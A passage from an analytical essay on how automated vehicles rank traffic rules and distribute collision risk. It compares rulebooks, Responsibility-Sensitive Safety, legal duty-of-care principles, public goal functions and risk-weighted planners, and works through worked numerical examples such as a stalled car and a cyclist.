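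The way a rule measures violations matters most when the vehicle has to break it. If a speed rule gives 1 penalty point for any speed above 45 km/h, a car already doing 46 km/h gets no further penalty for doing 80. Censi and colleagues therefore measure how long the car exceeds the limit, and possibly by how much. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies.

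In the stalled-car scene, suppose the cyclist should have 1.5 metres of room. Three rules give these scores:

| Trajectory | Missing room for the cyclist | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 m | 0 m | 2,400 s |
| Cross now | 0.6 m | 1.2 m | 0 s |
| Cross later | 0 m | 1.2 m | 8 s |

The cyclist's room ranks above both the line and the delay, and nobody has ranked the line against the delay. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly, *x* does better on some higher-ranked rule:

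$$x\lesssim y\iff \forall r:\; r(x)>r(y)\Rightarrow \exists\, r'>r:\; r'(x)<r'(y)$$

Crossing later causes 8 seconds more delay than crossing now, but it is the better trajectory because it does better on the cyclist's room, which ranks above delay. Staying beats crossing now for the same reason. However, the rulebook doesn't determine whether staying is better than crossing later. Staying is worse on delay and crossing later is worse on the line, but neither of these rules ranks above the other, and both trajectories score zero on the only higher rule.

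### What an unranked pair leaves to the engineer

The vehicle still has to act, so an engineer has to decide how the two rules rank. The vehicle waits 40 minutes if the line ranks above delay, and crosses after 8 seconds if the order is reversed. The engineer can also rank the rules equally, in which case the vehicle takes the action with the lower weighted total. If a metre over the line counts as much as 60 seconds of delay, crossing later scores 80 and staying scores 2,400, so the vehicle crosses. If the tow truck were only a minute away, staying would score 60 and the vehicle would wait. This uses weights as an ordinary cost function does, but only for this pair of rules, so no choice of weight can make the vehicle take room from the cyclist to save time.

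Censi and colleagues proved that adding priorities in this way never reverses a rulebook's existing preferences. A regulator could therefore publish an incomplete rulebook, and each manufacturer could finish it without contradicting it. Adding a new rule is guaranteed to preserve existing preferences only if the rule goes at the bottom of the order. This limit is awkward because the rules that developers discover after an incident, such as how to treat a stopped school bus, usually belong near the top.

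nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, far too many to debate one by one, so they proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen ordered groups, which leaves 66 pairs of groups. They also argued that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability, and that these should come from regulation after a public debate.

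They present the unranked pairs as a useful freedom for details that nobody cares about. But people may also leave a pair unranked because they could not agree, or because they never thought of it, and the rulebook looks the same in all three cases. Some of these omissions matter, such as one that leaves open whether a vehicle may block a road for 40 minutes. Rulebook writers should record why they left each important pair unranked.

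### When a centimetre outweighs forty minutes

Under a strict ranking, any breach of a higher rule, however small, outweighs all breaches of lower ones. Suppose the planner predicts that crossing later would leave a second cyclist 1.49 metres of room instead of 1.5. That breaches the highest rule, so the vehicle stays where it is for 40 minutes. A cost function that adds one point per second of delay would need a weight of about 240,000 points per metre of missing room to produce the same choice. This result is absurd, and also unstable because a vehicle cannot predict a cyclist's position to the centimetre.

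The remedy in Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, is to give each rule a threshold:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau)=\max\{\rho_r(\tau)-\gamma_r,\;0\}$$

Here *ρ*<sub>*r*</sub> is the risk that trajectory *τ* breaks rule *r*, and *γ*<sub>*r*</sub> is the largest acceptable risk. Every trajectory below the threshold gets a zero, and the lower-ranked rules then decide between them. With a threshold of 5 centimetres, a shortfall of 1 centimetre no longer matters. But a shortfall of 6 centimetres would still outweigh any delay. Thresholds work best where a breach just above them is serious.

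The designer also chooses how to measure the risk, for instance as the average violation, the worst case or the level that a violation exceeds with only a given small probability. Wongpiromsarn shows how much this choice matters using an example with invented probabilities. A car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that someone steps out whatever the car does. Slowing at all adds 0.9 percentage points to that chance, because a pedestrian may think the car is letting them cross, and braking hard adds a further 1 percentage point.

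Slowing gently then raises the chance of a collision from 0.1% to 1%, but lowers the impact speed only from 15 to about 13 m/s. If the rule measures the square of the impact speed, slowing gently is on average nearly eight times as bad as maintaining speed. Braking hard to a stop or moving a metre sideways avoids the collision.

Any of the four manoeuvres can rank first under the same order of rules, depending on the thresholds. If a 0.1% chance of collision is acceptable, the car keeps its speed. Otherwise, it moves over if being a metre out of position is acceptable and brakes hard if not. If the designer considers only the worst case, and accepts an impact at 14 m/s but not at 15 m/s, the car slows gently. People can therefore learn little about how a vehicle will drive from the order of its rules unless the developer also publishes the thresholds.

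### Rule hierarchies in planners

The 2019 paper mostly leaves open how a planner can find the best trajectory quickly enough. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) offers an algorithm that first completes the ranking, so that no pair of rules is left unranked, and then works down from the top rule. At each level it divides the possible driving policies into boxes and discards the boxes that cannot contain the best one. If some policy meets a rule's threshold, the algorithm keeps every policy that could meet it and moves to the next level. It can stop at any time and return a policy with a proven limit on how far it is from the best.

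The algorithm requires the maximum rate at which each risk can change as the policy changes. Near a collision, a slight difference in steering can change the risk a great deal, so the boxes have to be small and the search takes longer. The tests used a synthetic problem and a simulated highway merge with rules for collisions, braking by the vehicle behind, headway and comfort. The rule about the vehicle behind is welcome because simpler lists, such as Smith's, leave out that vehicle's driver.

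*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) arranges slack variables in tiers by priority. As with Gerdes and Thornton's ranking of collisions, an order built from weights is strict only if the weights are far enough apart. With smaller gaps, a 40-minute delay could outweigh the missing centimetre. That would be an improvement, but the developer could no longer promise a strict order.

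The ranking of trajectories also depends on how violations of each rule are measured. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules as formulas, combined them in rulebooks and found that the rulebooks agreed well with people's preferences between trajectories. They offer two ways to measure violations of the required distance to other vehicles: the largest shortfall at any moment, or the sum of the shortfalls at all moments. Suppose one trajectory comes 0.5 metres too close once and another comes 0.3 metres too close at three successive moments. The second trajectory ranks higher by largest shortfall (0.3 metres against 0.5), but the first ranks higher by the sum (0.5 against 0.9).

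Chang and colleagues also describe a single score for a whole trajectory. Each broken rule adds 2<sup>*m*</sup> points, where *m* is the number of rules that rank below it. In the stalled-car scene, staying breaks only the delay rule and scores 1, while crossing later breaks the delay and line rules and scores 2. Staying wins, although the rulebook left the two unranked, because the score treats 8 seconds and 40 minutes of delay as the same violation. Such a score is useful for finding failures in simulation, but it should not decide what a vehicle does. (Wongpiromsarn is also an author of ScenicRules and of the 2019 paper, so much of the evidence for rulebooks comes from closely connected researchers.)

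Real vehicles already make choices that look like rankings. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo vehicle that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Few people would dispute putting a person above lane-keeping, as the Waymo did. But the Tesla put comfort above staying on the correct side of the road, and with a written hierarchy, somebody would have had to defend that order beforehand.

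### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The cyclist's rule in the rulebook used a fixed distance of 1.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculate safe distances from speeds and braking ability. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and automated driving systems. It turns five rules into mathematics:

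1. Do not run into the vehicle in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

To follow another car safely, the rear car needs enough room to stop even if the front car suddenly brakes hard:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

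The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v*<sub>*r*</sub> and *v*<sub>*f*</sub>, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to *a*<sub>acc</sub>. It then brakes at no less than *b*<sub>min</sub>, while the front car brakes at no more than *b*<sub>max</sub>. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 metres before braking, reaches 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

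Much of that comes from the cautious assumption about the rear car's brakes. If the rear car were also sure to brake at 8 m/s², 14 metres would be enough. The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. At 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres, and the rear car is 5 metres short. Assuming harder braking by the front car would cover more cases but spread the traffic out, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

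If the distance becomes too short, the rear car has to brake after its response time until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse. On a road with several parallel lanes, the planner can calculate the required response to each car separately and obey all the resulting limits, without considering every combination of cars.

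*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that RSS expresses its rules as equations of motion rather than in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly met this objection by formalising the model for motion along the road and proving in a theorem prover that it prevents collisions.

RSS has another formula for road users who approach each other, which applies to the cyclist. With the same response time and acceleration for both, braking of at least 4 m/s² for the vehicle and 2 m/s² for the cyclist, and both moving at 5 m/s, the safe distance is about 22 metres. If the vehicle needs 25 metres of the cyclist's lane to get past, the cyclist covers another 25 metres while it does so. The cyclist would have to be about 72 metres away when the vehicle pulls out, but is only 40 metres away. RSS would allow the vehicle to cross now only if 0.9 metres counted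 as a safe sideways distance. Otherwise the vehicle has to wait for the cyclist to pass, but RSS has no rule about whether the vehicle may cross the double line afterwards.

RSS is meant to ensure that the vehicle never causes a crash and that it makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It does not rank the people who could be hurt when somebody else errs and no permitted manoeuvre avoids every collision. Gerdes pointed out in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that the vehicle will still do something then, whether or not anyone designed its response.

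Censi and colleagues ran an experiment that illustrates ranking by fault, which they regard as the core of RSS. They fed a planner false data in which two vehicles appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while its car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted the same, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. That is fair to the people in the other lane, who had done nothing wrong. But a strict ranking would produce the same choice even if staying would kill someone and swerving would only dent a door.

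### Taking priorities from the law

Gerdes and a group of engineers at Ford looked to American law for the missing priorities. In his 2016 work with Thornton, Gerdes had let a vehicle weigh most traffic laws against other aims. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, is much stricter.

Their highest principle is the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. The vehicle owes this duty to each road user separately and may not breach it towards one person to solve a conflict with another. It may break a traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would do more harm, and breaking it would not breach the duty of care to anyone else. Otherwise it follows explicit rules. Where a rule uses words that call for judgement, such as "practicable",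 the vehicle may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

The exception for imminent collisions rests on the necessity defence, which excuses someone who broke a law because there was no other reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. Courts have also read some traffic rules flexibly. D'Amato and colleagues cite a Texas ruling that leaving a lane to some degree is not an offence if it is a prudent way to avoid an unexpected fallen branch or a stray cyclist. That ruling nearly settles Lin's example of the branch on the highway, but it concerned staying in a lane, not crossing a double yellow line, and it applies only in Texas.

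The law can therefore treat the same movement across the line in three ways:

| Situation | Legal position under these principles |
|---|---|
| The traffic code lets drivers cross the line to pass an obstruction, and the other lane is clear | Crossing is lawful |
| Someone steps out from beside the stalled car, the vehicle cannot stop in time, and the other lane is empty | Crossing breaks the code, but necessity excuses it |
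| The code has no exception, and nobody is in danger | Crossing is unlawful, however common it is |

In the last case the vehicle waits for the tow truck. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict obedience may reduce mobility, and they want developers to ask regulators to change rules that do not improve safety. Going through regulators takes far longer than 40 minutes, but it prevents each company from privately deciding which laws its vehicles obey. One added exception for stationary obstructions would solve the problem for every vehicle.

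Many experts would be more flexible. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists about an automated vehicle stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The oncoming lane was empty, and the passenger was on the way to an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were willing to bend the traffic rules when following them strictly would defeat other important aims. One remarked that a vehicle allowed to take no risk might never move. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts, but the interviews suggest that leaving crossing the line and delaying the passenger unranked reflects a real disagreement.

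A harder objection concerns the duty of care. D'Amato and colleagues translate it into a minimum distance around the vehicle, which depends on speed, road surface and the type of road user. The vehicle may not bring anyone new inside that distance, even to prevent a collision with someone else. Suppose a person steps out from beside the stalled car while the cyclist is passing. If swerving would miss both of them but leave the cyclist 10 centimetres less than the minimum, the vehicle has to brake in its lane and hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues warn that too large a distance rules out useful escape manoeuvres, and they criticise RSS on that ground. A smaller distance makes the problem rarer but does not remove it. The principle would be better if it forbade only creating a serious risk of injury to the cyclist, not every small intrusion.

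The law also requires relatively little of people who did not create a danger. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, considers a vehicle that could take on a small risk to itself and its passengers to spare others an equal or greater one. The vehicle behind the stalled car might, for example, stop where it shields the stranded driver from approaching traffic. A specification that bases all its priorities on drivers' legal duties may assign no value to doing so.

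Finally, someone still has to turn "reasonable" into numbers. Gerdes argues in *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* that a simple model can do this while leaving developers some freedom. Two vehicles that both follow the principles could therefore leave the cyclist different amounts of room.

### Public goals for breaking traffic rules

A 2020 expert report for the European Commission recommended careful consideration of when automated vehicles might be allowed to break traffic rules. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), three of whom had worked on that report, propose in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that governments consult the public and then define an "ethical goal function", a formula that rates behaviour mainly by its safety. A vehicle could use it to decide when breaking a rule is better than obeying it. Countries could choose different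 values, test them in simulation and revise them as incidents occur. Manufacturers could still give their vehicles a sporty or comfortable driving style within those limits.

Reed and colleagues examined responses to a Law Commission of England and Wales consultation that had 178 respondents. Some would never let an automated vehicle exceed the speed limit, while others would allow it briefly, for example to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrives. Most would let a vehicle mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, a small majority would let it do so to make way for an emergency vehicle, and about a third would let it do so to keep traffic flowing. Reed and colleagues take this disagreement as evidence that no list of exceptions will be enough, but it is also evidence that agreeing on the formula will be difficult.

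The proposal does not supply a formula, and any formula needs weights. If ten people in other vehicles are also stuck for 40 minutes, they lose 400 minutes in total, worth about $133 at an invented value of $20 an hour. With the American figure of $11.6 million for preventing a death, the formula would favour crossing the line unless the chance of killing someone was above about 1 in 87,000. Few ministers would want to defend that number in public, but developers who weigh delay against risk already use a number like it without publishing it. The best argument for the proposal is that it would make such numbers public.

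Another difficulty is deciding when the formula should apply. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that if it applies only in exceptional situations, someone has to define those situations in advance, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary. If it applies all the time, it can override any traffic rule, so other people can no longer rely on the vehicle to obey them. Predictability matters for safety. Reed and colleagues cite Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stop.

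For common situations such as a blocked lane, a written exception is better than a formula, because drivers can learn it and the police can check it. The formula would be most useful for rare combinations that no legislator will write a rule about, provided that it never trades off the duty not to endanger others.

### A scene nobody imagined

If a loose horse takes the cyclist's place, a rulebook whose highest rule measures the distance to pedestrians and cyclists gives it no protection. Crossing now then scores the same as crossing later on every rule except delay, where it is 8 seconds better, so the planner ranks driving straight at the horse above waiting. It computes this ranking as it would any other. A public goal function would have the same weakness if it listed the road users who count.

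RSS does better because its formulas need only positions, speeds and limits on how others will move, so the vehicle would keep its distance from the horse without identifying it. The limits would be wrong, since a frightened horse can bolt sideways much faster than a cyclist, but a developer can assign very cautious limits to anything the software does not recognise. The duty of care also covers the horse, and a rider who may be lying on the road nearby. A court can apply that duty to events that no one foresaw, but only afterwards. During the drive, the planner has only the distances that engineers derived from the duty, so those distances also need to include a default for unknown objects.

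D'Amato and colleagues include one such default. If perception fails while a collision is imminent, the vehicle must assume that the hazard is still there, even if it can no longer locate it. Uber's and Cruise's vehicles did the opposite when they lost track of the women they hit.

None of these defaults settles whether to stay or to cross once the horse has gone, so the rules still need a ranking. The most robust option is probably a rulebook that puts protecting every object that could be alive first, with distances calculated as in RSS, and takes its lower rules from the traffic code and its exceptions. The planner needs a ranking for any unranked pairs of rules before it can drive, and once these are filled in, a deliberate public decision can't be distinguished from an engineer's guess. The vehicle should therefore record every choice that depended on a priority the engineers added.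 Regulators could use those records to see which of the unranked pairs matter on real roads.

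## Dividing risk between passengers and other people

A rulebook can put people's safety above everything else and still leave open whose safety comes first. This question comes up on every trip. If a vehicle between a truck and a cyclist moves 20 centimetres towards the cyclist, it is less likely to hit the truck and more likely to hit the cyclist. If it drives a little faster past a row of parked cars, its passengers save time, but anyone who steps out from between them would be hit harder. If it follows the car ahead more closely, the people in that car bear some of the added risk.

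Each of these changes is tiny, but a fleet repeats them all day. Suppose that each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles passes 100 cyclists a day, and that passing slightly closer adds a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting each one (the number of cyclists and the added risk are invented). The fleet would then hit about 16 more cyclists a year, though no single pass would look dangerous.

### Goodall's case for risk management

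Public debate has mostly been about a much rarer choice. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Versions for cars replace the tram with a vehicle that must hit one group or another. Goodall argued in 2016 that such puzzles are useful for testing a strategy, as with his two motorcyclists, but are a poor model of driving because they offer only two options, each with a certain outcome.

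He described a vehicle that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. On these figures, there is a 63% chance that she runs out and a 2% chance that a lane change hits another car. If only a lane change can save her, the vehicle should change lanes unless hitting the other car would be more than about 30 times as bad as hitting her.

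Goodall saw practical advantages in this approach. It always produces a recommendation, and after a crash, investigators can retrace the calculation and engineers can correct a wrong probability or severity. Under Gerdes and Thornton's ranking of collisions, by contrast, a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even when braking would make the crash much milder.

He also saw that minimising total risk can be unfair. A Google patent from 2014 describes a vehicle in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To lower the total risk, the vehicle moves away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, though neither group had agreed to it. Small cars also tend to be cheap, so poorer drivers could bear more of the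 risk.

Goodall also doubted that the penalty for a possible death should be proportional to its probability. A 50% chance of killing one person has the same expected harm as a 0.5% chance for each of 100 people, but most people would find the first much worse. He suggested a penalty that rises faster as death becomes more likely. This would make a planner less likely to concentrate danger on one person in an emergency, but would change little in ordinary driving, where every probability is tiny.

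### Two ways to pass a cyclist

Suppose a vehicle can pass a cyclist on either of two trajectories. The table gives each person's chance of the same serious injury, out of 10,000.

| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Higher individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Over a million encounters between a car and a cyclist, option A would injure 200 passengers and 800 cyclists, while option B would injure 600 of each. A planner that minimises total injuries picks A, and a planner that protects whoever faces the greatest risk picks B. Choosing B spares 200 cyclists but injures 400 more passengers.

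Minimising total risk is easiest to defend if everyone is a passenger as often as a cyclist, because A then gives each person the lower risk overall. But many people cycle every day and never take a robotaxi. They get the higher risk and no benefit from the trip, whereas the passenger chose to take it. This is a good reason to accept some extra total risk to protect the cyclist, but the rule of protecting the worst-off person sets no limit on how much. It would still favour B if B gave the passenger and the cyclist a risk of 7.9 each, which would nearly quadruple the passenger's risk to lower the cyclist's by about 1%.

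Now suppose that the cyclist has just ridden through a red light, and that the planner counts only half of a rule-breaker's risk. The totals become 6 for A and 9 for B, so A wins by more. If the discount also applies when the planner looks for the worst-off person, the highest risk is 4 in A and 6 in B, so the planner switches to A under that principle too. Any discount above 25% causes this switch, even though the cyclist is just as likely as before to get hurt in either option.

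### A planner that combines the principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner built at the Technical University of Munich that uses both of these principles and three more. For each possible trajectory, a neural network predicts how other road users will move. The planner then calculates each person's probability of a collision with the vehicle and multiplies it by a severity between 0 and 1. A person's risk is the highest value of this product during the trajectory.

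The severity depends largely on how much the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, this is

$$\text{speed change of A}=\frac{\text{mass of B}}{\text{mass of A}+\text{mass of B}}\times u$$

where *u* is their speed relative to each other, which follows from how fast each is moving and the angle between their directions. The fraction divides *u* between them. If a 1.8-tonne automated vehicle touches a 15-tonne truck, its own passengers undergo 89% of the change in speed. If it touches a 1-tonne car, they undergo 36% and the people in the small car undergo 64%. The vehicle in Google's patent thus makes its passengers safer partly by passing the danger on to the small car.

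A formula fitted to American crash records uses the change in speed to estimate the chance of serious injury. It has separate versions for vehicle occupants and for pedestrians and cyclists, and it does not use personal features such as age or sex.

The planner then sets aside every trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, provided that at least one other remains. If none does, it ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk. Otherwise it adds the costs of comfort and progress to this cost of risk:

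$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

The next table applies the four terms to the two trajectories past the cyclist, again in units of 1 in 10,000. It discounts half of the cyclist's risk because the cyclist rode through the red light.

| Term | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J*<sub>*B*</sub>, Bayes | Average risk | 5 | 6 |
| *J*<sub>*E*</sub>, equality | Average difference between two people's risks | 6 | 0 |
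| *J*<sub>*M*</sub>, maximin | Worst possible injury, however unlikely | Same as B | Same as A |
| *J*<sub>*R*</sub>, responsibility | Discount for people who caused the danger | 2 | 1.5 |

With weights of 0.53 for Bayes and 0.12 for equality, which come from a later survey, A costs 3.37 and B costs 3.18 before the discount, so the planner picks B. With the discount, A costs 2.31 and B about 2.39, so it picks A. (As printed, the formula averages the Bayes term over the number of people but not the discount. The table averages both, because otherwise any discount above half would reward the planner for endangering the cyclist.)

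The maximin term depends only on how severe the injuries would be, not on their probability, so it differs from the risk-based principle that favored B in the first table. Leaving out probability also makes the term far larger than the others. A severity of 0.5 is about a thousand times an average risk of 5 in 10,000. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore raise the severity to a power, but it takes a power of about 11 to bring 0.5 down to the size of that risk. The choice of power can easily matter more than the weight.

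To decide who is responsible, the planner calculates the area that each road user could reach while obeying traffic rules. If a collision would happen outside that area, the road user must have broken a rule. The planner also always gives slightly less weight to the risk to people in motor vehicles, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. One aim of assigning responsibility is to discourage pedestrians from walking out in front of automated vehicles because they know the vehicles will stop.

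This aim is a weak reason for the discount, since few pedestrians will know the discount exists and those who simply make a mistake lose protection too. The software also cannot tell why someone broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life. A cyclist who swerves around a pothole that the sensors missed would also appear to be at fault. Because the software can so easily misjudge fault, the discount should be small enough to matter only when two trajectories are nearly equal.

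### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

The 2022 paper tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. In his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) used the survey weights, with 0.35 for maximin, and also tested each principle alone. He compared these with a selfish planner that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and a baseline planner with no cost for risk. The table shows the total severity of all injuries in the simulated crashes.

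| Planner | Own vehicle | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The biggest improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused 46% less harm than the baseline, because avoiding a crash to protect the vehicle's passengers usually protects the other party too. Replacing the selfish planner with the combined one reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% and increased harm to the vehicle's passengers by 6%. Harm to other road users, mostly people in motor vehicles, rose by about a third. The dissertation groups them with pedestrians and cyclists, which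 makes this increase easy to miss.

The maximin principle is supposed to protect the worst-off, but used alone it harmed pedestrians and cyclists more than the selfish planner did. The likely reason is that it ignores probability, so a planner using it will accept a probable moderate injury to avoid a very unlikely severe one. The equality principle protected pedestrians and cyclists best but raised total harm by 36% compared with Bayes. It can make two risks equal by raising the lower one, and it rates a risk of 6 for each person the same as a risk of 60 for each.

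The combined planner hardly improved on Bayes alone. It lowered harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.08 but raised total harm by 0.31. Differences this small may be due to chance, since one serious injury can add nearly a full point. The dissertation therefore gives good evidence for counting everyone's risk, but very little for this mixture of principles.

Adding a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 to the combined planner lowered total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a drop almost ten times the gap between the combined and selfish planners. In one scenario with oncoming trucks, the vehicle overtook a slow scooter when there was no limit, but stayed behind it under a stricter limit. Tightening the limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, however, raised total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulated traffic, which follows fixed paths and never brakes for a slow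 vehicle.

Because of those fixed paths, he could not test the responsibility principle. Many of the scenarios were also designed to be dangerous, so the totals do not predict injuries on real roads. The university had tested the planner only in simulation when it announced plans for trials on a research vehicle, according to TUM (2023).

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The maximin results support the first point. The second is less damaging because weights exist to settle such conflicts, but somebody has to justify the weights. Geisslinger found that the principles usually lead to similar trajectories, though in some scenarios the trajectories were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A developer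 should show those scenarios to regulators and the public.

### Risk from other people's point of view

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the vehicle's own information. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that this overlooks part of the danger, because safety also depends on what other people can see and predict. For example, if an automated vehicle overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, that driver cannot anticipate the move, even though the vehicle has planned its exact path.

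Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore calculates two risks for each encounter. The first uses the vehicle's uncertainty about the other road user, and the second uses the other road user's estimated uncertainty about the vehicle. An egoistic version minimises the first, an altruistic version the second, and a collective version the average of the two. They ran the three versions in 683 scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. They repeated the altruistic and collective runs with low, moderate and high levels of the other road user's uncertainty about the vehicle.

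Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version did worst overall, because it put the vehicle in much more danger without consistently making others safer than the collective version did. This is a reason to be wary of specifying that a vehicle should always put other people first.

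Taking the other point of view also changed how the vehicle drove. At one T-junction, the egoistic version turned left before an approaching car arrived, whereas the collective version let the car pass first. At a merge, the collective version accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to take a larger gap when they could not. At the T-junctions, the collective version covered only about 1% less distance on average than the egoistic one.

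The study measured risk with the same model that the planner used to minimise it, so it doesn't establish that the method would reduce crashes. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, using the same value for everyone in a scene. A driver looking straight at the vehicle would therefore get the same value as one who has it in a blind spot, although the method was designed to account for that difference. As in the Munich study, the simulated traffic did not react to the vehicle.

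### Scoring trajectories by people's reasons

A manoeuvre can be bad for someone even when it is unlikely to injure them. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores trajectories by how well they fit the reasons of the people affected. In its simulation, a vehicle follows a cyclist at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is not allowed. A policymaker wants the vehicle to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants room and does not want a car close behind for long.

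Each criterion scores every moment of a trajectory from 0 to 1. The method averages each criterion's scores over time and combines the averages using weights. It compared staying behind with overtaking at a small, medium or large distance. With equal weights, overtaking at the smallest distance scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Slight changes in the weights could change which option scored highest.

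It is worrying that the smallest gap scored best, and the way the cyclist's score is calculated may explain why. A companion study uses a comfortable distance of 8 metres. With that setting, a moment spent 1.5 metres from the cyclist scores 0.27 and a moment at 0.5 metres scores 0.22. Most cyclists would call the first a normal pass and the second terrifying. Averaging over time shrinks the difference further, because the vehicle is beside the cyclist only briefly. The method needs to impose a minimum passing distance before adding up the scores.

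Suryana and colleagues also multiply the result by a balance factor, which falls as the weights become more unequal and reaches zero if one person's weight is zero. The factor is meant to keep anyone from being ignored, but it is the same for every trajectory, so it cannot change which one is chosen unless it reduces all the scores to zero. A developer can use it to detect lopsided weights, but it gives the cyclist no extra protection on the road.

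The companion study, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), uses similar scores and has the vehicle look for a new plan if anyone's score falls below 0.7. A standard controller stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With this rule, the vehicle looked for a new plan when the driver's score fell below the threshold after about 11 seconds. It briefly crossed into the other lane, overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds.

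This is a sensible way to notice that a plan has become unreasonable for someone, but as Suryana and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't determine whose reason should prevail. Here, a few seconds of impatience were enough to make the planner relax a traffic rule. The road was empty, but the method would react just as quickly on a road with a hidden bend. A developer should therefore use it to trigger a search for alternatives, without changing the limits on risk.

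### What surveys can settle

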